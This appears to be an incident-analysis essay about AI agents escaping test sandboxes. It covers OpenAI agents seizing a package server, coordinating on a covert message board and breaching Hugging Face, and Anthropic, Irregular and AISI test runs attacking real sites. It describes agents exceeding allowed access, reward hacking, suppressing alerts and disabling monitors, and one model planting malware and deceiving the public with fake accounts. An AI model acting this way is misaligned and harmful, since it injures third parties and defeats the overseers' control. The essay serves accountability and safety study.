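OpenAI also had a restart that went wrong. On 5 July 2026 it found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its servers. It rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and four days later agents from those tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates and figures to trace the causes outwards from the faulty server, although it describes the agents in far more detail than the staff.

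### The package server

The proximate cause was a set of flaws in the package server, which could reach the internet to fetch software although the agents using it could not. OpenAI found that agents first made the server send requests for them on 26 May. On 26 June they used a different flaw to give themselves administrator rights. Their traffic grew so heavy that the server failed late on 4 July.

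Responders took the server offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and preserved the server's storage, so the agents' old messages may still exist. A rebuilt server went into service at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had blocked the known route to administrator rights and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server by another route.

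The repair had lasted 46 hours and 50 minutes, but the agents probably needed much less time, because the hacking tests did not resume until 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the report's log gives exact times and fits better with when the tests resumed.

Over the next three days, agents collected login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. One agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on 11 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

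This attack would not have happened in the same way without flaws in the package server, but OpenAI had already tried to remove the flaws it knew about. If an event happens again through a different fault after the first is fixed, something else is probably causing it. In this case, the agents kept looking for a way out, and the server had more than one flaw they could use.

OpenAI's central web cache gave agents another way onto the internet besides the server. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload got online through the cache and used exposed login details to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

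### Shared logins and the message board

OpenAI gave many research workloads the same login for the package server. Agents used it to leave files for each other without needing to exploit a flaw, and these files became the first message board. Agents also started from this login when they obtained administrator rights in June, so the shared login passes the "but for" test for the June takeover.

It does not pass for July, at least not directly. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads during the rebuild, and agents still reached the internet and created a new board. An indirect effect is possible, because the main model in the attack had been in training while the old board and the unauthorised internet access were available. It could have learnt during that period how the server could be used.

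The agents didn't need the new board to escape either, since they had already reached the internet when it started. OpenAI's log dates the first message on it to 16:01 on 8 July, about 16 hours after the escape. Wijk and colleagues put the start of the main board at 23:00, almost exactly seven hours later. San Francisco is seven hours behind UTC in July, so somebody may have failed to convert a time, or the two accounts may describe different boards.

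The board mattered more for what followed. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins and posted them on the board for the others. Without the board, a single agent might still have broken in, but hundreds could hardly have joined the attack in two days.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

The hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

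If agents discussed *N* tasks, the share of unsolved tasks they discussed was 0.93*N*/198, and the share of the other 700 was 0.07*N*/700. The ratio of these shares is about 47 whatever *N* is, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. OpenAI rounded the 93%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. OpenAI does not give *N*, but even if agents discussed every unsolved task, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

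This is a very strong association, but it does not prove that unsolvable tasks caused the escape. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't solve it keeps working and has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. If agents on unsolved tasks worked ten times as long as the others, an unsolved task would be only about five times as likely to appear per hour of work.

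The smaller number may understate the effect of impossible tasks, because one way they could lead to trouble is by keeping agents busy for longer. The right repair depends on the cause. If working time explains most of the association, a shorter time limit would help. If agents misbehave because they have no honest way to finish, the laboratory needs to let them report that a task is impossible.

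The unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Agents on the board also influenced each other, so the tasks they discussed are not independent observations. A few early users with unsolved tasks could have attracted others in the same position. OpenAI could test the causal claim by replaying solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks with equal time limits, though not on the main model while it remains locked away.

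The pattern also appeared in tasks outside ExploitGym, the hacking test, which is some evidence for the causal claim. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried to get them by attacking the package server. OpenAI says it did not intend to set an impossible task. On 12 May, an agent that needed an unreachable protein database left a note on the server asking other agents for it.

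Unsolvable tasks don't explain why the agents went as far as Hugging Face, since most of them already had the answers. Some had read the public paper and code for ExploitGym, which describe a check on how an agent got its answer, and they assumed OpenAI's version would include it. According to OpenAI, its version had no such check, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. If the agents had known there was no check, many would probably have submitted their answers and stopped, and OpenAI would have recorded false passes but there would have been no attack.

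According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian report relaying Fortune, the scoring also gave an agent caught cheating the same failing grade as one that admitted it couldn't answer. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who raised this point with two co-authors, thinks it was probably one of the reasons for the behaviour.

Suppose a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and let *q* be the chance that cheating goes unnoticed. An honest admission of failure scores 0 and cheating scores *q* on average, so cheating has the higher expected score whenever *q* is above 0. If the scorer subtracts a penalty *c* from a cheat it catches, the expected score from cheating becomes *q* − (1 − *q*)*c*, which is negative only when *c* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). The penalty must therefore exceed about 0.11 if nine cheats in ten are caught,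 and 9 if only one in ten is caught.

However, an evaluation score doesn't normally change the model, so the agents gained nothing from passing. The scoring could influence them only because training had taught them to seek high scores.

### Training that rewarded going out of bounds

OpenAI found examples of such training when it reread old transcripts. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set a particular time for a post on a practice website, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

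This kind of probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which is useful when a model stays within its limits.

OpenAI writes only that these rewards may have contributed to the attack, and its evidence supports little more than that. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it might probe more only because it has become better at probing. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so the main model's training was not necessary for every act in it, though some of those agents used material that the main model's agents had shared.

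Better evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic that Financiarul also describes. Researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for taking known shortcuts, and it became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can spread to unfamiliar situations, but not how much this effect contributed to OpenAI's incident.

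### Monitoring aimed at other work

Before the incident, OpenAI was already automatically monitoring models' chains of thought in many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It did not monitor the hacking tests this way, which was odd because those tests ran without the usual safeguards.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The first theft of internal data was at 04:38 on 11 July, and 30 hours before that was the evening of 9 July. OpenAI's log shows agents on the internet almost two days before that evening. The replay therefore seems to start from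 a later escape on 9 July, when an agent got past network controls that had previously blocked it.

In the replay, monitoring seems to be the layer that most clearly passes the "but for" test, but this result calls for caution. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learnt from the incident, so they were already adapted to detect this kind of activity. An alert also only helps if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

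A real incident in September provides stronger evidence about detection. When a model in training reached the internet through a wrong setting, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI reported agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

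The tests also left out the instructions OpenAI gives its models in public products. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it. One agent was enough to find a way in and share it, so the instructions might have made the attack much smaller or delayed it.

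### Who knew what, and when

By the time agents attacked Hugging Face, several groups at OpenAI had seen part of the problem.

| Date | Who noticed | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not report what the team did or whom it told |
| 27 June | Responders, after an automatic alert | The hacking test was producing suspicious network activity, and agents were using the package server as a message board and a stepping stone | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
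| 4 and 5 July | Responders, after the server failed | Somebody had taken over the server with administrator rights | OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI does not name who approved the restart | The known route to administrator rights was closed | The hacking tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intruder had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
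| 19 July | Responders, after an automatic alert | Accounts linked to the package server were behaving unusually | OpenAI began stopping the runs that day and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. One team knew, but the people with the authority to stop the tests may not have. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July were not aware of the board or of what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them, which is fair because some people missed the warnings and others saw them but didn't act.

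This suggests a "but for" test for escalation. OpenAI stopped the tests on 5 July, but this did not prevent the attack. If the people who decided on the restart had also known what the teams of 26 May and 27 June knew, they would have known that agents had repeatedly escaped and cooperated, not only that a server was faulty. It is hard to believe that they would then have resumed the tests in two days, but this is a judgement, and no outsider is known to have interviewed them about it.

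The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, the second on the day after Independence Day. If alerts were equally likely on any day, all three would fall on weekends about once in 43 times. An investigator should ask for the on-call rota but shouldn't treat the coincidence as a finding, because anyone who searches a timeline after an accident will find a few patterns like this.

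### Hindsight bias

The table above makes the attack look almost inevitable, partly because it leaves out everything that produced no result. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975. He gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred and told the others nothing about how the war ended. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the events described.

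People who had not read an ending gave a British victory about a one in three chance, while those who had read that the British won put it at well over half. The ending also changed which facts people thought were important. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but they could not.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their predictions, many students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An engineer at OpenAI who now recalls being worried in June may therefore be sincere but mistaken, and messages from June would be better evidence of what the engineer thought at the time.

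To correct for hindsight, investigators need to know how many similar warnings led nowhere. The decision of 27 June would look like an unlucky exception if OpenAI's tool had raised 500 such warnings in June and staff had rightly dismissed the other 499, but it would look careless if the tool had raised only five. OpenAI has not published the number.

Investigators could also borrow Fischhoff's method by giving on-call engineers at another laboratory the file from 27 June, without the ending, and asking what they would do. They would have to mix it with files from alerts that turned out to be harmless, so that the engineers couldn't guess how it ended. If most of the engineers would have let the run continue, the laboratory under investigation should look at its rules and training before it looks at the person on duty.

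### What was reasonable on each date

The team that noticed the activity around 26 May had seen agents on the internet, which the rules forbade. This was already a containment failure, so it was reasonable to expect the team to tell the security staff, even though the team had no reason to predict an attack on Hugging Face. The team may have told them, and somebody else may have failed to follow up.

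The decision of 27 June is more difficult. Hacking tests produce traffic that looks like hacking, so an alert from one is less alarming than an alert from an office computer. Stopping a run also costs money. If, to use invented figures, a pause costs $50,000 and a breach of another company costs $5 million, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a breach. But on 27 June nobody had seen what such a breach would cost, so a responder might in good faith have used a much lower figure for the harm.

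But the responders had more than an alert, because they had already established that agents were communicating and moving across the network through the package server. The agents had also gained administrator rights the evening before. The responders' advice is hard to defend if they knew about those rights. If they didn't, it was a poor but understandable decision, and a rule requiring a pause after any unauthorised contact between agents would have spared them from making it.

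On 5 July, the responders did much of what a good security team should do. They cut the agents off, preserved the evidence and closed the hole. The next day, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw. The responders did not work out why agents had sought administrator rights, but that omission looks worse in hindsight than it probably felt during a holiday weekend, with a broken server to replace.

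The restart on 7 July is the least defensible decision, even without knowledge of the attack. OpenAI put agents back to work on the same test, through the same kind of server, after finding that such agents had taken over the last one. Many companies would repair a server and resume work within two days of an intrusion, but they would not reconnect the intruder.

There is little sign that anyone tried hard to break out of the rebuilt server before it was restarted. OpenAI's log records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, but not who made them. At best they showed that certain routes were closed. It would have been reasonable to require a day of attacks by OpenAI's own security specialists before restarting, even if nobody foresaw the Hugging Face incident.

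By 16 July, the attack on Hugging Face was over, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems. Asking then whether its agents were the intruders could have helped OpenAI. It's hard to insist that a company should suspect itself after reading about a break-in elsewhere, but OpenAI had more reason than most to do so, because it had found agents in control of a server eleven days earlier.

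On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Responders spent some of that time finding out which runs were responsible. But OpenAI knew by then that agents could seize administrator rights, and it could reasonably have stopped all the hacking tests first and identified the runs responsible afterwards.

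### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch Challenger, the shuttle lost in 1986. Seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for this. Engineers examined the damage each time, concluded that the risk was acceptable and treated the damage as normal when it happened again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers she studied mostly followed their procedures, so looking for rule-breakers would have missed the problem. NASA came to accept falling foam in a similar way before it lost Columbia.

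Some of OpenAI's history fits this description. Its log shows agents writing a file to the package server as early as 20 April. They were using the server to reach the internet in May and to coordinate in June, and the tests mostly continued throughout. But normalisation requires people to see the same deviation repeatedly and get used to it, and separate groups at OpenAI seem to have seen different parts of the agents' activity, perhaps only once each.

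Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits the warnings better. She used the term for the way an organisation's division of work keeps people from seeing the whole problem, even when nobody is hiding anything. A research team may regard a message board as strange model behaviour, while a security team sees a compromised server. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

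Normalisation is more plausible as an explanation for the training. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to reduce, and writes that it can't ensure every training task is solvable as intended. Researchers who see thousands of small cheats and broken tasks could easily come to treat them as routine. But the published record doesn't show what OpenAI's researchers thought, and without messages or interviews from the time, saying they had become complacent would be a guess.

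The two explanations call for different repairs. If people had grown used to cheating, they would need to decide in advance how much of it they may accept before stopping. If information had stayed within separate teams, one person would need to receive every report of an agent going out of bounds.

### A rare coincidence or a standing failure?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals.

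All three conditions were common at OpenAI for weeks, so it isn't much of a coincidence that they eventually occurred together. About a fifth of the tasks in the test had never been solved, and OpenAI had trained the main model to persist. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May and started again within three days of the rebuild.

OpenAI could still be right that such behaviour is rare per run, because an event that is very unlikely in any single run can be almost certain to happen across many runs. If one run in 100,000 leads to an escape, a laboratory that carries out a million runs should expect ten escapes, and the chance of having none is only about one in 22,000.

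California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of it. It also says that OpenAI claims to have learnt of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report instead attributes the discovery to the company's own alert of 19 July, and says that information from Hugging Face helped establish the connection the next day.

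Fischhoff's results should make people suspicious of the phrase "entirely foreseeable". After 26 May, OpenAI could certainly foresee that agents would reach the internet again, because they had already done it. It could also foresee that they might misuse someone else's systems. It is much less clear that anyone could have predicted hundreds of agents cooperating in a break-in. Liability may depend on which of these outcomes the court considers, but the risk of agents reaching the internet again was enough to justify stronger containment.

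CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these incidents are losses of control during testing that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report relaying NBC News, the state says OpenAI has made only 27 of them public. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

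Even if many of the 80 were minor, the number is hard to reconcile with a rare confluence. It doesn't establish Bonta's claim about culture. To assess that, one would want to see how OpenAI's managers weighed specific safety requests against deadlines. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it also makes the problem sound common.

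Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. He objects that the company's report leaves out its employees' reasoning. He also reads the report as showing that a team saw the message board in late May and decided not to intervene or tell its superiors. That may be what happened, but OpenAI reports only what the team observed.

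His point about the second model is stronger. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had trained that model differently in the later stages of its training. A problem that appears in two models is less likely to be an accident of how OpenAI trained one of them, although the second model benefited from the first one's work.

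OpenAI's position is closer to its critics' than the word "rare" suggests. In its summary, OpenAI lists weak escalation among the causes and accepts that its safeguards did not cover all of its internal tests. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary, published the same day, it writes that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI admits that it fell short of a standard, not only that an earlier response was possible.

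The evidence favours the critics on the main question. Agents escaped in May, June and July, and people who had noticed the escapes could not get the tests stopped for long enough to find out why they happened. A rare combination of circumstances doesn't explain this, though it might explain why the attack happened on 11 July and why Hugging Face was the victim.

### The missing process review

OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing, including the practices that shaped its response before the attack. It does not appear to have published the results. When California sued in November, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He did not say that the framework came from the review, and even if it did,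 a framework for judging agents would not explain what staff did.

The review is the only announced inquiry by OpenAI that could fill the largest gaps in the chronology. Readers would need it to answer at least these questions:

- Whom did the team tell after its observation in late May, and what did they reply?
- Did the on-call staff of 27 June know that agents had gained administrator rights?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and had anyone told them about the message board?
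- How many similar alerts had staff investigated and dismissed that summer?

OpenAI could answer all four without revealing anything useful to an attacker or naming a single employee.

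## Investigating a failure that lies between two organisations

OpenAI ran its own sandbox, so it holds the answers to those questions. Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments that another firm, Irregular, built, and each company held only part of the evidence.

### Why a shared boundary fails

When one organisation runs a boundary and another relies on it, each has reason to believe the other has checked it. The firm that builds the test environment expects its customer to speak up if the settings are wrong, while the customer expects the specialist firm to have got them right. Similarly, at Pirbright, Merial relied on IAH's treatment plant to destroy live virus, but IAH's safety officer didn't know the virus was coming.

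A boundary can be less safe when two organisations share the job of checking it than when one does it alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check catches 90% of wrong settings. One organisation that always checks will miss 10%. If two organisations each check only half the time because they expect the other to do it, each catches 45%. If their misses are independent, together they will miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. They will miss more if a tight deadline makes both skip the same checks.

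An investigator should begin with what each side had in writing before the event: the contract, the description of the test, the model's instructions and the network settings. An assumption that one side wrote down and the other never saw is a likely source of the failure. The investigator then has to find out who could have tested that assumption, how long that would have taken, and whether testing it was anybody's job.

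The two organisations should establish the facts together but write their findings separately. Neither can reconstruct the event alone, since the laboratory usually has the transcripts and the testing firm has the network settings. But the firm wants to keep its customer, and the laboratory doesn't want to look careless, so a joint report that both must approve will tend to leave out whatever embarrasses either. Separate findings let readers see where the organisations disagree.

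### What Anthropic and Irregular had in writing

In every incident, Claude had internet access, although Anthropic had told it in the instructions that it did not. In July, Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but in the same report it called the cause a misconfiguration that neither company had known about. If it was a misunderstanding, the partner, Irregular, might have left the connection open on purpose, thinking that Anthropic wanted it open. If it was a misconfiguration, both companies wanted the connection closed and somebody set it up wrongly. Better paperwork would prevent a misunderstanding, but a connection test would catch the open connection in either case.

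By 31 August, the stated cause had changed to a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This wording places the fault on Irregular's side, whereas a misunderstanding involves both parties.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that the internet access was unintentional, which suggests a misconfiguration, but it also explains that some realistic tests need controlled internet access and that settings vary between experiments. Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings". There was probably both a wrong setting and some confusion about what the two companies had agreed. Neither company's account reproduces the setup documents that would settle this.

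Anthropic and Irregular also describe the model's instructions differently. Anthropic says that its prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where Claude could look. Irregular says that in the test it discusses most, the instructions gave the addresses inside its network where the model should find its target. Both can be true, because giving a model an address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But readers are likely to blame the instructions if they rely on Anthropic's account and the models if they rely on Irregular's, and publishing the prompt would let them judge for themselves.

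### Who could have tested the assumption

Either company could have tried to load a public web page from inside the test machine. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet path beforehand or watching the logs live would have revealed the problem sooner. It also concedes that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic also had evidence in its own files that the environment was open. The earliest known incident was in January, so a transcript showing this existed for about six months before anyone noticed. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model reached the real internet by its 30th action in a run of 1,881.

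Irregular typically ran thousands of simulations before a model's release and delivered the results in 48 to 72 hours. It mentions this schedule as background, not as a cause, but an investigator should ask whether it left anyone time to test the connection. If it didn't, the schedule was a systemic cause, and laboratories that asked for such fast results helped to create it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
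|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 attacks a third party from an Irregular test; nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review, sees signs of internet access and halts all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations, of which it reaches two |
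| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of an incident in the same test environment |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

Anthropic didn't notify Irregular until four days after halting its own tests. In the meantime, other laboratories' models could have been running in environments with the same fault. Nobody has reported any harm from those days, and two of them were a weekend. Even so, a laboratory that finds a fault in a supplier's environment should tell the supplier the same day, because only the supplier can fix it for every customer.

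### Two investigations that don't match

Anthropic and Irregular ran separate inquiries rather than a joint review with agreed facts. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying on 30 July that the firm's own investigation was continuing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler described it as running in parallel with Anthropic's. Irregular then waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its findings. This was considerate towards them, but it meant that the only party that had worked with all the laboratories involved was the last to explain what happened.

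Irregular focuses on one test, in which a model helps a malicious employee to reach a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known domain. In a few runs, models attacked the real site at that domain. The site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily exploit it. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This helps to explain why they were hard to notice among so much authorised hacking.

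Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and does not consider the later disclosures by other laboratories materially separate incidents. Anthropic reports that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name explains Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, but not why Mythos 5 published a malicious software package or why an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets until it found one it could break into. Correcting one scenario would not have prevented all these incidents, though Irregular may be right that they had the same kind of network fault.

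Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about the models. Irregular believes its main incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models' behaviour was more serious than anything in its earlier safety reports.

METR's review may not resolve the disagreement about the cause. Anthropic says the agreement lets METR read transcripts and question Anthropic's employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic doesn't mention access to Irregular's staff or network settings, which an investigator would need to tell a misunderstanding from a misconfiguration.

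### When several laboratories share a cause

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also exploited a real website during an Irregular test, because the site's domain matched the name of the fictional target. The Google and Meta incidents also came from tests linked to Irregular.

Google's case is hard to fit into Irregular's account. Irregular describes models attacking one site with the matching name and, in one instance, a second site with a similar name, but Gemini entered three companies' systems.

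A review confined to one laboratory can't measure the total harm. According to Irregular, models from several customers were involved in the incident with the matching name. Each laboratory would count the attacked company as one victim, and only Irregular could see that several laboratories' models had attacked the same company. Adding the laboratories' totals would count that company more than once.

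Such a review can also misjudge the cause. An investigator who sees only Claude's runs may look for something peculiar to Claude or to the way Anthropic ordered its tests. But other developers' models left through the same connection, which makes the environment a much more likely cause. This also shows that models trained by different companies will attack a real site in these circumstances, so the models may still be part of the cause.

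After the first two disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Cases from more of Irregular's customers add little evidence of how often test environments are badly configured, because they all involve the same supplier. They are better evidence of how models behave in badly configured environments.

Irregular could help most by publishing, for each model, how many runs had internet access and how many of those ended in an attack. The models faced similar tests, so these figures would allow a fairer comparison than any laboratory could make alone. The laboratories, as Irregular's customers, would have to consent, and those whose models did badly might refuse, so they should agree before the tests begin to share such figures.

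### Internet access on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately left the internet connection open, partly so that agents could download tools. From 25 to 28 July, it tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

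The attack on the public software project began when Mythos 5 searched the web for words connected with the exercise and found the project, which was unrelated. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that coincidences led the agent to two developers, one of whom had a public email address that shared a term with the range's records. Mythos 5 disguised its malicious code as a fix. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that when a member of the public warned of malware, the agent denied it, then timed an endorsement from a second fake account to look independent.

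AISI's technical report names five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which describes three of them. AISI's shorter public account suggests that the other two are a fault in the task's instructions and the lack of monitoring designed for evaluations.

| Possible factor | Reported by | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
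| Internet access was on | Out-Law | Proximate: it let the agents reach real people |
| The developers' cyber classifiers were off | Out-Law | Proximate: it removed a filter that might have blocked the attack |
| Nobody told the agents what they must not do on the internet | Out-Law | Systemic: AISI had not thought such rules clearly necessary |
| A faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its scope | AISI (probable match) | Contributing: it affected only some runs |
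| No monitoring was built to watch evaluations as they ran | AISI (probable match) | Systemic: it would have left later runs unwatched too |

The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt did identify the networks that agents could attack and name several systems as out of bounds, but it didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

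AISI left out such instructions because they had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make models behave acceptably without detailed rules. So AISI was relying on a boundary that the developers had built, much as Anthropic relied on Irregular's. The developers, in turn, let AISI switch off their classifiers and relied on AISI's containment.

The most useful systemic finding is that AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI says it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so an investigator would want to know why this one was an exception and who approved it. Willison was more surprised by the unrestricted network than by the attacks, which he thought were to be expected once AISI had also switched off the filters.

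The incident also shows how one developer's agent can affect another's. In one of its two unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. OpenAI could have seen its own model using the token, but it needed AISI's help to learn where the token came from.

### Was Anthropic's case an operational failure?

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. The logs leave little doubt that Claude attacked real systems. The dispute is about why. Anthropic claimed in July that its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

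The claim has some merit. If the environments had been sealed, Claude could not have reached the organisations, and Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have happened. The people running the test had also given Claude false information, and in an exercise designed to look realistic, a realistic-looking target is weak evidence that the target is real. The best way to test the claim is to look at what each model could have known and what it did next.

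| Model | What it could have known | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | It considered that its target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks | It tried to leave the task eight times before the attack, but couldn't |
| Opus 4.7 | It recognised in all four runs that the company was real | No |
| Mythos 5 | It wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would not be acceptable | No; its session timed out while it was preparing another package |
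| Internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica | Yes, when it recognised that a system it had broken into was real |

The January incident best fits Anthropic's operational explanation. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to give up, but the environment didn't allow it to stop. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented the attack.

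The Opus 4.7 case fits less well. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have helped, but the network settings would be a weak excuse for a person who knowingly broke into a real company.

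Mythos 5 is the hardest case to call an operational failure. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original could ignore the question and did so 27% of the time. But the original explicitly called the environment simulated in response to most of the remaining evidence.

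Anthropic then edited the evidence at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When there were signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still carried on about 45% of the time, much as before. This is further evidence that the stated belief was partly an excuse.

Telling the model flatly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder of the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a sentence at the start of a day-long run.

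Anthropic has also revised its view of the research model's decision to stop. In July, it cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But the same model continued attacking in most later replays, and Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

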